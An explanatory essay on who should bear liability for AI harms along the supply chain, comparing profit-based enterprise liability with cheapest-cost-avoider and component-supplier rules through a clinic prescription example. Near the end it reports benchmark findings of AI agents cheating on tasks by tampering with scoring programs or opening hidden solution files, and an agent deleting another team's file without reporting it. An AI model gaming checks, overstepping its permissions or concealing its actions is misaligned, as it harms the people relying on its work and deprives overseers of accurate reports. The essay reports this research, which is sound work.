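# Who should pay when an AI system causes harm: matching liability to profit along the deployment chain

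## The parties to an AI product, and what gains and harms mean

AI liability law concerns who pays when an AI system injures people or costs them money. The system itself cannot pay, since it is not a legal person and owns nothing, so a person or company must. There are usually several candidates. One company trains a model, another adapts it, a third builds a service on it, and a hospital, a bank or a private individual uses the service. Each of them gains something from the product, and often more than one of them could have made it safer. One proposal is that those who profit should pay in proportion to what they earn. Judging that proposal requires knowing who the parties are, what counts as earning, and what "paying" means, since the party that compensates a victim often does not bear the final loss.

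### The chain

The model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains a general-purpose AI model and releases it or sells access to it. The developer chooses the training data and the model's design, and builds in any safety behaviour, such as refusing certain requests. Few companies can afford this work. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, conservatively put the cost of developing a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $100 million.

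A fine-tuner trains an existing model further for its own purpose, usually on data that the developer lacks. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes a typical commercial arrangement. The developer keeps the model's parameters, the learned numbers that make it work, on its own computers. The fine-tuner cleans its data, uploads them and pays a fee that usually rises with their volume. It then pays an inference fee for using the model, based on how much text goes in and comes out. For the legal assistant CoCounsel, the data were about 30,000 legal questions, which lawyers and engineers refined over six months.

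Other developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download and alter. Such a developer may earn nothing from a given fine-tuner, and it gives up direct control over what happens to the model next, as Teichmann (2026) points out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*. A fine-tuner can make the model riskier by making it more capable or by weakening the developer's safeguards. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) stress in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that it can do either unintentionally.

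It is not settled how much fine-tuning makes a company a developer in its own right. Hacker and colleagues find that the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, can be read as imposing a developer's duties after any fine-tuning, at least for the part that changed, or only after a change that significantly alters the model's risks. A Californian bill drew the line at $10 million spent on fine-tuning. That threshold is easy to apply, but it misses a company that removes a model's safeguards cheaply.

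The deployer builds a model into a product or service and offers it to others, often through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another). It decides what the product is for, what instructions come with it and how the model's output is checked before it reaches the customer. The customer pays the deployer. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), deployers heavily influence how people interpret and use a model. Many also fine-tune the model.

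The end user is the person or firm that uses the finished product. It controls which tasks the product does, what information goes in and, in a workplace, whether anybody reads the output before acting on it. The end user isn't paid for this but benefits from using the product. Finally, a third party is someone who suffers harm but has no contract with anyone in the chain, no control over the product and no right to a fee.

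(Readers of the AI Act will find the word "deployer" used for professional end users. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call this unhelpful and keep the word for the business in the middle, which is the sense it has here.)

Knowledge, like control, is divided among the parties. Developers know the general failings of their models but not how each model will be used, and end users, who know the use, may never hear of the failings, as Reed and colleagues observe. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, and they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Companies keep some of what they know secret for commercial reasons. Other risks are not yet known to anyone, because a risk can arise from the combination of two companies' work and appear only in use. Even so, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that software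 providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, who may have little practical control over the risk.

A chain is also a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 public documents and identifies about 9,700 linked organisations, which it describes as a network, not a line. Model developers rely on chip makers, cloud companies, data-labelling firms and investors. One organisation often holds several positions. OpenAI, for example, is both a developer and a deployer because it trains models and runs a chatbot on them. Anyone writing a rule that charged everyone who profits would have to decide whether it covers chip makers and investors, who profit a good deal but are not involved in a clinic's software.

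### Gains

People who say that a company "makes money from AI" may mean its revenue, its profit, or a rise in its value. Revenue is what customers pay. Profit is what remains after costs, and a company with very large revenue can have none. A company's value can rise while it runs at a loss, making its shareholders rich, because buyers of the shares expect profits later. Adding that rise to the later profits would count the same money twice.

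Users gain too. The buyer's surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its buyer and what the buyer pays for it. A clinic that would have paid up to $50,000 for a program and gets it for $20,000 has a surplus of $30,000, though this amount doesn't appear in its accounts. Some of the benefit also goes to people who neither sell nor buy the product, such as patients whose prescriptions arrive a day sooner.

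These gains can move in opposite directions. Qian and colleagues built a mathematical model of one developer and two competing firms that fine-tune its model and sell the results. When policy makes the firms compete harder on quality, consumer surplus and the developer's profit rise, while the firms' profits fall. So if liability were divided by gains, each party's share would change with the level of competition, even if the product and its dangers stayed the same.

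The most workable definition of a party's gains is the value it gets from the product. For a firm, this is profit, and for a user, it is what the product is worth to them beyond its price. Basing liability on revenue would overcharge businesses with thin margins, and share prices reflect expectations as well as results. Profit is also an imperfect measure, because a developer that spends all its income on growth shows no profit.

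### Harms

The victim may be the user. Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. Her claims included negligence and product liability, and a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, as AI Frontiers reported in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). The victim may also be a third party, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Writers, artists and other rights holders can be harmed too, when a developer trains a model on their works or the model's output resembles them. Their loss is usually financial, and a loss from training may occur before there is any deployer or end user.

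Legal rules cover these harms unevenly. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss of data that is not used professionally. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the directive. An applicant who loses a loan because of a faulty credit-scoring system would need another legal ground. Partly for this reason, *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues for matching the rule to the application and the type of injury rather than using a single rule for all AI harm.

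### The legal terms

Under negligence, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that a claimant in English law must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused a foreseeable loss. Strict liability makes a party pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care.

Product liability makes the manufacturer or seller of a defective product pay for injuries that the defect causes. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, it is a leading example of strict liability, so the claimant has to prove the defect but not carelessness. However, since 1998, influential American guidance has called for judges to assess a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, a test that Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes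 as closer to negligence.

Whether software counts as a product also depends on the country. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the EU directive covers AI systems whether customers install them or use them over the internet, and the new rules apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A&O Shearman writes that the English statute generally covers AI only when it is inside a physical object.

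The remaining terms concern cases with more than one payer. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of several liable parties, so the victim doesn't have to find out how much each contributed to the harm. Recourse is the right of a party that has paid a victim to recover some or all of the sum from another liable party. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. For example, AI vendors offer indemnities against intellectual property claims over their systems' output, according to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*. A liability cap is a contractual or statutory limit on how much a party has to pay.

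### Owing the victim and bearing the cost

Recourse, indemnities and caps can all separate the party that owes the victim from the party that ultimately bears the cost. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal initiative backed by the Ministry of Justice, considered a public hospital trust that uses another company's AI diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even though it took all reasonable steps, according to A&O Shearman. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer under a 1978 Act. If it recovered the full amount, the developer would bear the cost, even though the trust was the party that owed the patient. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the trust would bear the cost itself.

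Contracts can move the cost again. They are the primary and often the only basis for allocating liability within the chain, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. A deployer may find that its customers insist on protection while the model developer refuses to give any, which A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle". A deployer can also try to pass the cost on through its prices. If it expects to pay victims $1m a year, it can try to charge its customers $1m more, and to the extent that they accept, they bear the cost without appearing in court.

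The two questions can therefore have different answers, as they already do in European law. The European Parliament and Council allow an injured person to claim the full sum from either the manufacturer of a product or the manufacturer of a defective component inside it, and no contract may reduce what that person receives. National law governs how the two manufacturers then divide the payment. If the component maker is a small software company, the two may even agree beforehand that it will owe its larger customer nothing. Sharing by profit could likewise be a rule for dividing the payment between companies after the victim has the money.

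### The clinic example

Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, describes a medical chain in which one company supplies a voice recognition model, a second builds it into a diagnostic tool, and a hospital uses the tool on patients. An invented case with the same structure and round numbers makes the competing rules easier to compare.

A software firm sells clinics an assistant that drafts prescription renewals. The firm built the assistant on another company's model, so that company is the model developer, the firm is the deployer, and the clinics are the end users. The assistant sometimes harms patients by drafting a wrong dose or missing a dangerous combination of drugs. The expected harm to patients, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, is $4m a year. That could be 400 injuries a year at $10,000 each, or a one-in-ten chance of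 a $40m disaster in a given year.

A precaution is anything a party can pay for that lowers the expected harm. The two available precautions are for the developer to train the model further for safety and for the software firm to pay pharmacists to check drafts.

| Party | Yearly gain | Share of gains | Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $1m profit | 10% | Safety training | $0.6m | $2m |
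| Software firm | $3m profit | 30% | Pharmacist checks | $0.3m | $1m |
| Clinics | $6m surplus | 60% | None | – | – |

The gains are counted before anyone pays for precautions or harm. The example assumes that the effects of the two precautions add up, so taking both costs $0.9m and reduces the expected harm from $4m to $1m. Real precautions often overlap, since a pharmacist would catch some of the mistakes that better training also prevents. The example also leaves out what patients gain from quicker renewals. It treats patients as third parties, although a private patient would have a contract with the clinic.

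Each precaution prevents more harm than it costs, so a single owner of the whole chain who also had to pay for the harm would buy both. Separate companies may not, depending on how much of the harm each expects to pay for. The developer can prevent the most harm but gains the least, while the clinics gain the most and can't prevent any. Each party's share of the gains depends on whose gains are counted. Leaving out the clinics' surplus raises the developer's share from 10% to 25% and the software firm's from 30% to 75%.

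Teichmann gives four grounds for dividing legal duties along the chain: benefit, control over the system, ability to foresee the harm and capability to act against it. For the $4m of harm to the clinics' patients, as for harm from AI products generally, should each party's share of the harm match its share of the gains, and if not, what should determine it?

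## The case for making those who profit pay

The idea that burdens should go with benefits dates back to Roman law. The jurist Paulus, quoted in the emperor Justinian's sixth-century Digest, thought it natural for the advantages of a thing to go to whoever will bear its disadvantages. Later lawyers reversed this, saying that anyone who takes an advantage must also accept the burden attached to it. An English court applied the later version to a private housing estate in *Halsall v Brizell* (1957). Householders didn't have to use the estate's roads and drains, but those who did had to contribute to their upkeep. On this view, a company that profits from an AI product and leaves injured people to pay their own medical bills is like a householder who uses the road but won't contribute to its upkeep.

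### From employers to enterprises

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone in the course of work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised that employee well. A common justification is that the employer profits from the work and so should bear its risks.

Workers' compensation laws, which Britain and many American states passed around the turn of the twentieth century, went further by making employers compensate workers injured on the job even if nobody had been careless. Keating (2001), in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, traces the modern theory of enterprise liability to these laws. Under them, a worker hurt by a machine could collect without proving fault, but a passer-by hurt by the same machine could not. In 1914 the legal scholar Jeremiah Smith predicted that this division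 would unsettle the rest of the law. Young B. Smith argued in 1923 that vicarious liability rested on the same principle as workers' compensation, and in 1961 Guido Calabresi built a general economic theory on that principle.

Keating reduces enterprise liability to two propositions. The first is that an activity should bear the costs of its characteristic accidents, including those that reasonable care would not have prevented. The second is that the people who profit from the activity should share those costs, so that they don't fall on the injured person or on unrelated businesses. Under negligence, the injured person bears the cost of an accident that happens despite reasonable care. Enterprise liability covers only characteristic risks, so for software that drafts prescriptions it would include a wrong dose but not a nurse tripping over the computer's power cable.

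A 1968 American case applied this idea broadly. A drunk Coast Guard sailor, returning at night to his ship in a Brooklyn dry dock, turned some wheels on the dock wall and let water in. The ship slid off its supports and damaged the dock. Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable. He doubted that liability would prevent such accidents and relied instead on "a deeply rooted sentiment that a business enterprise cannot justly disclaim responsibility" for accidents characteristic of its activities (Keating, 1997, *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*). The benefit does not have to be money. In 1991 California's highest court held that the community should bear the costs when police officers abuse their authority, because the community benefits from policing.

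An organization that uses AI in place of staff is in much the same position as an employer. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered a hospital whose surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction. The group concluded that the hospital should be liable as it would be for a comparable mistake by a surgeon it employed. Otherwise, a hospital could escape liability by replacing staff with machines.

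### The economic argument

Economists have given several reasons for making the enterprise pay. According to Rabin, in *Some Thoughts on the Ideology of Enterprise Liability*, the legal scholar George Priest identified two at the core of enterprise liability theory: an enterprise can spread the cost of accidents better than a victim can, and it is usually better able to respond to safety incentives. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made a further argument about how much of a risky activity takes place.

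The number of accidents depends on how carefully a firm acts and how much it does. A software company can test every release thoroughly and still double the harm by selling to twice as many clinics. In a negligence case, the court rarely asks whether the company should have sold less, because it would have to know what each extra sale was worth. A careful company therefore pays nothing for the accidents that remain, and it keeps expanding as long as another sale is profitable, even if that sale does more harm than good.

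Under strict liability, the company pays for the remaining accidents, so it stops expanding once another sale would add more expected harm than gain. It still has a reason to be careful, since preventing accidents reduces what it owes.

Suppose the makers of the prescription assistant consider offering it to pain clinics, whose patients take more dangerous drugs. For simplicity, treat the developer, the software firm and the clinics as one business that collects all the gains. Each group of 100 pain clinics that uses the assistant adds $200,000 a year in expected harm, even with every reasonable precaution. The clinics that need the assistant most sign up first, so each new group adds less gain than the one before.

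| Pain clinics served | Yearly gain | Expected harm | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 200 | $800,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 300 | $950,000 | $600,000 | $350,000 |
| 400 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |

Under negligence, the careful business serves all 400 clinics, keeps $1m and leaves patients with $800,000 of harm. Under strict liability, it serves only 200, because the other 200 would add $200,000 of gains and $400,000 of harm that it would have to pay for.

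The same reasoning gives some support to dividing the harm in proportion to gains when there are several companies in the chain. Suppose the developer, the software firm and the clinics take 10%, 30% and 60% of the gains, as in the original example, and pay the same percentages of the harm. Going from 100 to 200 clinics adds $300,000 of gains and $200,000 of harm. The developer gains $30,000 and pays $20,000, the software firm gains $90,000 and pays $60,000, and the clinics gain $180,000 and pay $120,000, so all of them want the expansion. Going from 200 to 300 clinics adds more harm than gain, so all of them would lose. If the software firm had to pay for all the harm, it would gain $90,000 and pay $200,000 in even the first expansion, so it would refuse unless it could raise its prices.

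This result holds only if each party's share of the gains stays the same as sales grow. It also covers only how much to sell, not how safe to make the product. A company that buys a precaution pays the whole cost but saves only its own share of the harm prevented.

Shavell's argument has limits. Strict liability gives victims no reason to reduce their own risky activity, although patients can seldom do much about their clinic's software. It can also discourage too much activity when a product greatly benefits outsiders. And the argument applies only to accidents that care can't prevent. Judge Richard Posner relied on this limit in 1990 when he refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He reasoned that ordinary care would have prevented the leak, so negligence was a sufficient rule. By the same reasoning, the economic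 case for strict liability is weak when AI harm comes from careless testing, but stronger when it comes from errors that remain after careful testing.

### The fairness argument

Keating argues that fairness can justify enterprise liability even when it prevents no accidents. In the original clinic example, $1m of expected harm remains after both precautions, which could mean 100 patients a year losing $10,000 each. If nobody in the chain pays, those patients bear the whole loss while the companies and clinics keep $9.1m of gains. If the companies and clinics pay, they give up about 11% of those gains and no patient is left with a large loss. Keating finds the second arrangement fairer, drawing on Kantian social contract theory, in which fair rules are those that free and equal people could all accept. His claim holds only if the enterprise can spread the cost among those who benefit from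 the risk.

American judges often reason in this way. In a 1982 asbestos case, New Jersey's highest court held that the costs should fall on the manufacturers and distributors who profit from selling a product and on the buyers who profit from using it. Buyers contribute through higher prices. In the clinic example, the clinics would therefore pay along with the two companies. The legal scholar James Henderson studied judges' published reasons in product liability cases and found that they appealed to fairness more often than to efficiency, but had more difficulty explaining why fairness supported their decision.

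George Fletcher, another legal scholar, objected that spreading losses is a matter of how society distributes wealth. He argued that liability should depend on what people have done, not on who they are. On his view, a company's ability to absorb a loss is no reason to make it pay. Keating agrees that liability should depend on conduct, but replies that enterprise liability meets this standard because the enterprise has exposed others to a risk for its own benefit. A rich company that had no part in the prescription assistant would therefore owe the assistant's victims nothing.

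Political philosophers have developed a broader idea, the beneficiary-pays principle, mainly in debates about historical injustice and climate change. It can apply even to people who caused no harm. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), Daniel Butt argues that people who sincerely condemn an injustice should not keep what they gained from it while its victims go uncompensated. The principle fits a deployer that innocently builds a profitable service on a model whose developer unlawfully copied books. It fits a harm such as a wrong dose less well if everyone took reasonable care, because there may have been no injustice.

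The usual objection is that a beneficiary may have done nothing wrong. Robert Fullinwider gave a well-known example in 1975. A homeowner hires workers to repave a driveway, but an enemy of the homeowner redirects them to the driveway of a neighbour who is on holiday. The neighbour comes home to a better driveway that he never asked for, and it seems wrong to send him the bill.

Businesses in an AI chain, by contrast, chose to build, sell or use the product, expected to gain from it, and could have declined. This reply is convincing for a software firm or a clinic that knew of the risk. It is much weaker for someone whose pension fund happens to own shares in the developer, or for a patient who gets a prescription a day sooner. The beneficiary-pays principle also offers victims less than enterprise liability does, because most versions cap what a party owes at what it gained. If the assistant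 caused a $40m disaster, parties that had gained $10m would owe at most $10m.

### Benefit in European proposals

The Expert Group proposed strict liability for the "operator" of certain technologies, meaning the person who controls the risk of operating them and benefits from the operation. Its reasoning started from the traditional rule that a loss stays with the victim unless there is a convincing reason to move it. Under many existing forms of strict liability, the group observed, the reason is that someone exposed others to the risks of an activity that they controlled and benefited from.

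A self-driving car can have two operators. The frontend operator is the owner, who decides when and where to travel. The backend operator is the company that continuously updates the software and maps. The company benefits too, for example by using the data that the car generates or by charging fees that depend on how much the car drives. The group wanted the operator with more control over the risk to be liable. It used control to decide between them because benefit is often very hard to quantify, and relying on benefit alone would create uncertainty.

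The group intended this rule mainly for machines that move in public spaces, such as cars, drones and delivery robots. It doubted that strict liability suited surgical robots, because they put few people at risk and their patients have other legal protection. The rule probably would not have covered a prescription assistant either.

The next proposal was the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution with a draft law attached. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The draft defined the frontend operator by control and benefit, but the backend operator only by control. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, up to €2m for death or injury and €1m for property damage and certain financial losses. These limits applied to the combined claims of everyone harmed by the same operation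 of a system. Operators of other systems could have avoided liability by proving they had taken proper care.

The draft made operators jointly and severally liable and let them recover from each other according to how much control each had over the risk. Benefit therefore helped determine who counted as a frontend operator, but not how much each operator ultimately paid. If the clinics and the software firm had both been operators, the clinics' larger gains would not have increased their share.

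The Parliament could only ask the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission proposed a weaker one. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims under national law, but it left strict liability to a later review. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). That May, the Parliament's own internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*, a history of the file). The formal withdrawal notice appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

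The operator test still has supporters. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommended strict liability for a single operator who controls a high-risk system and benefits economically from it. When the Parliament debated AI liability again in October 2026, Socialist members called for the directive's revival and a Green member called for a new liability act, while a centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission defended withdrawing the directive, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Reviving the directive would not restore the benefit test, however, because the directive never contained it.

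Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reported that recent incidents had raised the question of who is responsible when AI agents cause harm before commercial release. Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants the new act to cover testing and development. A liability rule based on current profit would work badly here, since an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. The rule would have to count the profit the developer hopes to make later.

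### Measuring the gains

The Expert Group's own doubt about benefit is a serious objection to dividing harm by profit. A developer that runs at a loss might owe nothing, and a clinic's surplus doesn't appear in any accounts. Courts do calculate profits in some cases, such as when they order a copyright infringer to hand over what it earned from the infringement, but they usually do so by examining the infringer's own sales and costs. To divide harm across an AI chain, they would have to estimate what every party gained, including parties that earn nothing directly from the product.

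One reply is to use benefit only to decide who can be liable, and to set each party's share some other way. A court can see that a software firm benefits from a product without knowing whether it earned $2m or $3m. This makes the test workable, but it gives up the idea that shares should match gains. The test can also cover too many parties. Bertolini points out that a car's manufacturer, its mechanic, its network provider and the operator of a smart road might all count as operators. He would have one operator pay the victim first and then recover money from the others.

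Prices will move some of the cost towards those who benefit without anyone measuring gains, since a software firm that has to pay will try to charge the clinics more. But there is no reason to expect the shares to match the gains. In a textbook competitive market with straight-line supply and demand curves, a charge on each sale divides between buyers and sellers in proportion to what each side gains. Few real markets are that simple, and a small number of companies supply the most advanced AI models.

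### Profit without control

A party may also profit from a product without being able to make it safer, as the clinics do in the example. Making them pay might seem pointless to anyone who thinks liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Shavell's argument is part of the answer. A clinic that can't improve the assistant can still use it less. If the clinic has to pay for some of the harm, it has a reason to switch the assistant off for patients who take several dangerous drugs and keep it for routine renewals. This works only if the clinic knows roughly which uses are risky.

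Keating answers that liability can be justified even when it leads to no extra precaution, because it puts the costs of an activity on those who benefit from it. Friendly took the same view in the dry dock case. This is a reason to charge the clinics if liability is valued for fairness as well as for preventing accidents. If prevention is all that matters, charging them only transfers money and adds legal costs. But each dollar the clinics pay is one less for the developer to pay, and only the developer can train the model to be safer.

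## The case for making those who can prevent the harm pay

The best-known alternative to charging by profit comes from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Calabresi argued that accident law should be fair and should also keep down the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. Liability should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, whatever that party earns. Suppose a factory can prevent a $1,000 injury with a $100 guard, while its workers could prevent it only by working more slowly and losing $500 in wages. The factory should pay for the injury, even in a year when it is unprofitable.

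In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned this idea into a test for courts. The judge decides only which party was in the best position to weigh a precaution's cost against its benefit and act on the result. Under negligence, the judge has to do that weighing. The chosen party pays for the harm whether or not the precaution was worth taking, so it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The test suits AI in one respect, since few judges could say how much safety training is enough.

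In the clinic example, no single party is the cheapest avoider of all $4m of harm, because safety training and pharmacist checks prevent different mistakes. Each costs 30 cents per dollar of harm prevented. If each company has to pay for the mistakes it could have prevented, the developer will spend $0.6m on training to avoid owing $2m, and the software firm will spend $0.3m on pharmacist checks to avoid owing $1m. If the developer instead paid for 10% of all the harm, in line with its share of the gains, the $0.6m training would save it only $0.2m. No known precaution prevents the last $1m. Under Calabresi's reasoning, that cost should fall on the party most likely to find one, which is probably the developer for errors that start in the model.

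On this view, profit is at best a sign that a company controls a product, since a company that earns money from a product has often designed it and can change it. But the clinics gain the most and can't improve the assistant, while a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing. Calabresi's rule would still make that developer pay for any harm it was best placed to prevent. Many people would find this harsh, and it might discourage free releases.

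The App Association, a trade group for small software companies, also proposes assigning responsibility according to each party's knowledge and capacity to reduce risk. Its members stand to benefit from this principle because they often know less about a model than the large company that trained it.

### What each party can prevent and foresee

| Party | Harm it can reduce | What it can foresee |
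|---|---|---|
| Model developer | General faults, such as inventing facts or cheating on tasks | The model's known weaknesses in common uses |
| Fine-tuner | Errors and bias in the data it adds, and safeguards that its training weakens | Effects on its own task, but fewer of the effects elsewhere |
| Deployer | Outdated reference material, poor instructions and missing checks | Who will use the product, and what a mistake would cost them |
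| End user | Wrong inputs, unsuitable tasks and output that nobody reads | The facts of the individual case |

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, gives several examples of how harm can start after the developer's work is done. A company fine-tunes a model on news reports about misconduct at an organisation, and the model falsely accuses a professor who works there. An insurer builds a chatbot on its own past decisions, and the chatbot discriminates against the same customers those decisions did. A factory's maintenance assistant looks up an old manual and puts workers in danger. In each case, the company that chose the data or documents could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, since the developer had probably never seen them.

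Hacker and Holweg would divide testing in the same way. The developer would test the model under general conditions and publish its known risks, and the company that adapts the model would test the adapted version in the setting where people will use it. They conclude that the developer generally should not be responsible for a risk that comes only from the setting, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.

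End users are becoming less able to prevent harm. Buiten (2022) observes that partly autonomous systems shift control from users to producers. Unlike the clinics in the example, a real clinic might have a doctor read every draft, who could catch a wrong dose. If the assistant sends renewals by itself, the clinic can only decide whether to use it and for which patients.

### The law on component suppliers

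Courts faced a similar problem long before AI, because manufacturers often build other companies' parts into their products. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the 1998 American guidance on product liability, the supplier of a part is liable for harm that a defect in the part causes. The supplier usually isn't liable when another company builds a sound part into a dangerous product, unless the supplier participated substantially in the integration that made the product defective.

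In the 1980s, Vitek sold jaw implants that contained DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke down inside patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. In 1996 a federal appeals court refused to make DuPont pay, because Teflon was safe in many other uses and Vitek had designed the implant. The result fits Calabresi's reasoning, since DuPont would have had to study every product its customers made, while Vitek had to study only its own.

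The EU's product liability directive similarly holds the maker of a defective component liable if the main manufacturer controlled its integration and the component made the larger product defective, as the blog KI-Codex summarises. The component maker can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the larger product's design or in the main manufacturer's instructions.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) carries the law on component suppliers over to AI. It divides an AI system's life into programming, fine-tuning and implementation, and it proposes that courts consider:

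- the relative expertise of the parties
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the context in which the system operates
- whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and its risks
- how far each party took part in the outcome that caused the harm

Profit is not among these factors. Suppose the prescription assistant drafts a prescription for ten times the right dose. If the model often misplaces decimal points, whatever the task, it resembles a defective part and the developer should pay. If the model correctly copied the dose from the software firm's faulty drug list, the model worked properly and the firm should pay.

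The comparison with physical parts is weaker because a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it against. An engineer can test a bolt against its specification, but a model that makes one mistake in every thousand answers may be good enough for birthday poems and not for prescriptions. Whether the model is defective therefore depends on the uses its developer should have foreseen. A developer that advertises its model to clinics should foresee prescriptions. One that forbids medical use has a better defence, unless it knows that clinics are using the model anyway.

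A developer that keeps its model on its own computers has more chances to notice and correct a fault than a bolt maker has after selling its bolts. This is a reason to hold the developer liable for more of the harm.

### The fine-tuner's share

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law is wrong to treat fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model, as it usually does, because fine-tuning changes what the model can do, how it behaves and what risks it carries. She calls this "capability reconfiguration" and would base fine-tuners' liability on their control over the change. A hospital supplier that retrains a model on its own records would be liable for biases those records add, but not for every fault the model already had.

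Under Zhang's proposal, a fine-tuner would owe a duty of care throughout the process and would be separately liable for its data. For new capabilities, a court would ask what a reasonable fine-tuner should have foreseen, so ignorance alone would not be a defence. Fine-tuners would also have to disclose risks and keep records.

However, a fine-tuner may not know what it has changed. Williams and colleagues report that even harmless new data can weaken the safeguards. A fine-tuner with limited access to the model may be unable to detect or repair the damage. The developer can't foresee every change either. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, possibly because the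 causal link is hard to prove.

Hacker and Holweg suggest a way to trace the cause. If the developer keeps the original model, an investigator can give it the input that led to the harm and see whether it produces the same output. If it doesn't, the fault probably lies in the fine-tuning or in how the deployer used the model.

This test would work well for the false accusation against the professor, where the fine-tuner's data introduced the error. It would work less well where fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards. The original model would pass because the fine-tuner caused the change, but the developer may have been able to prevent the harm at lower cost by building safeguards that survive ordinary fine-tuning, or at least by warning customers. Models also give different answers to the same input, so an investigator would have to repeat the test many times.

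### How much deployers control

A developer might accept all of this and still argue that deployers control most of the risk, because they choose the model's task and decide what it may do without supervision.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, provides evidence against the strong form of this claim. One of its tests measures how often AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) cheat on ordinary work, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

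Gray Swan gave 20 models the same 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from the same company also differed widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5) but much too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

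Because the scenarios were the same for every model, the developers' work probably accounts for most of this gap. A deployer that changed only the model in its product could go from almost no cheating to cheating in most runs. One developer's training also protects every business that uses the model, whereas each deployer would have to pay for its own checks. An article in Lawfare makes the related argument that product liability pushes manufacturers towards safer design from the start.

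However, the deployer usually chooses the model. Now that the results are public, a deployer can easily avoid a model that cheats in most runs, so the figures also strengthen the case for making a deployer pay if it picks such a model for unsupervised work. The figures don't measure which party controls more of the risk, because Gray Swan did not vary the deployers' precautions.

A low cheating rate is not a general sign of safety either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to developers.

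Other experiments varied things that a deployer controls. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) gave agents 89 computing tasks, left the solutions and tests in a folder that the agents could open, and compared different instructions. For two of the five models, the table gives the share of runs in which the model opened the files.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
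|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| General warning against unintended shortcuts | 15.9% | 59.8% |
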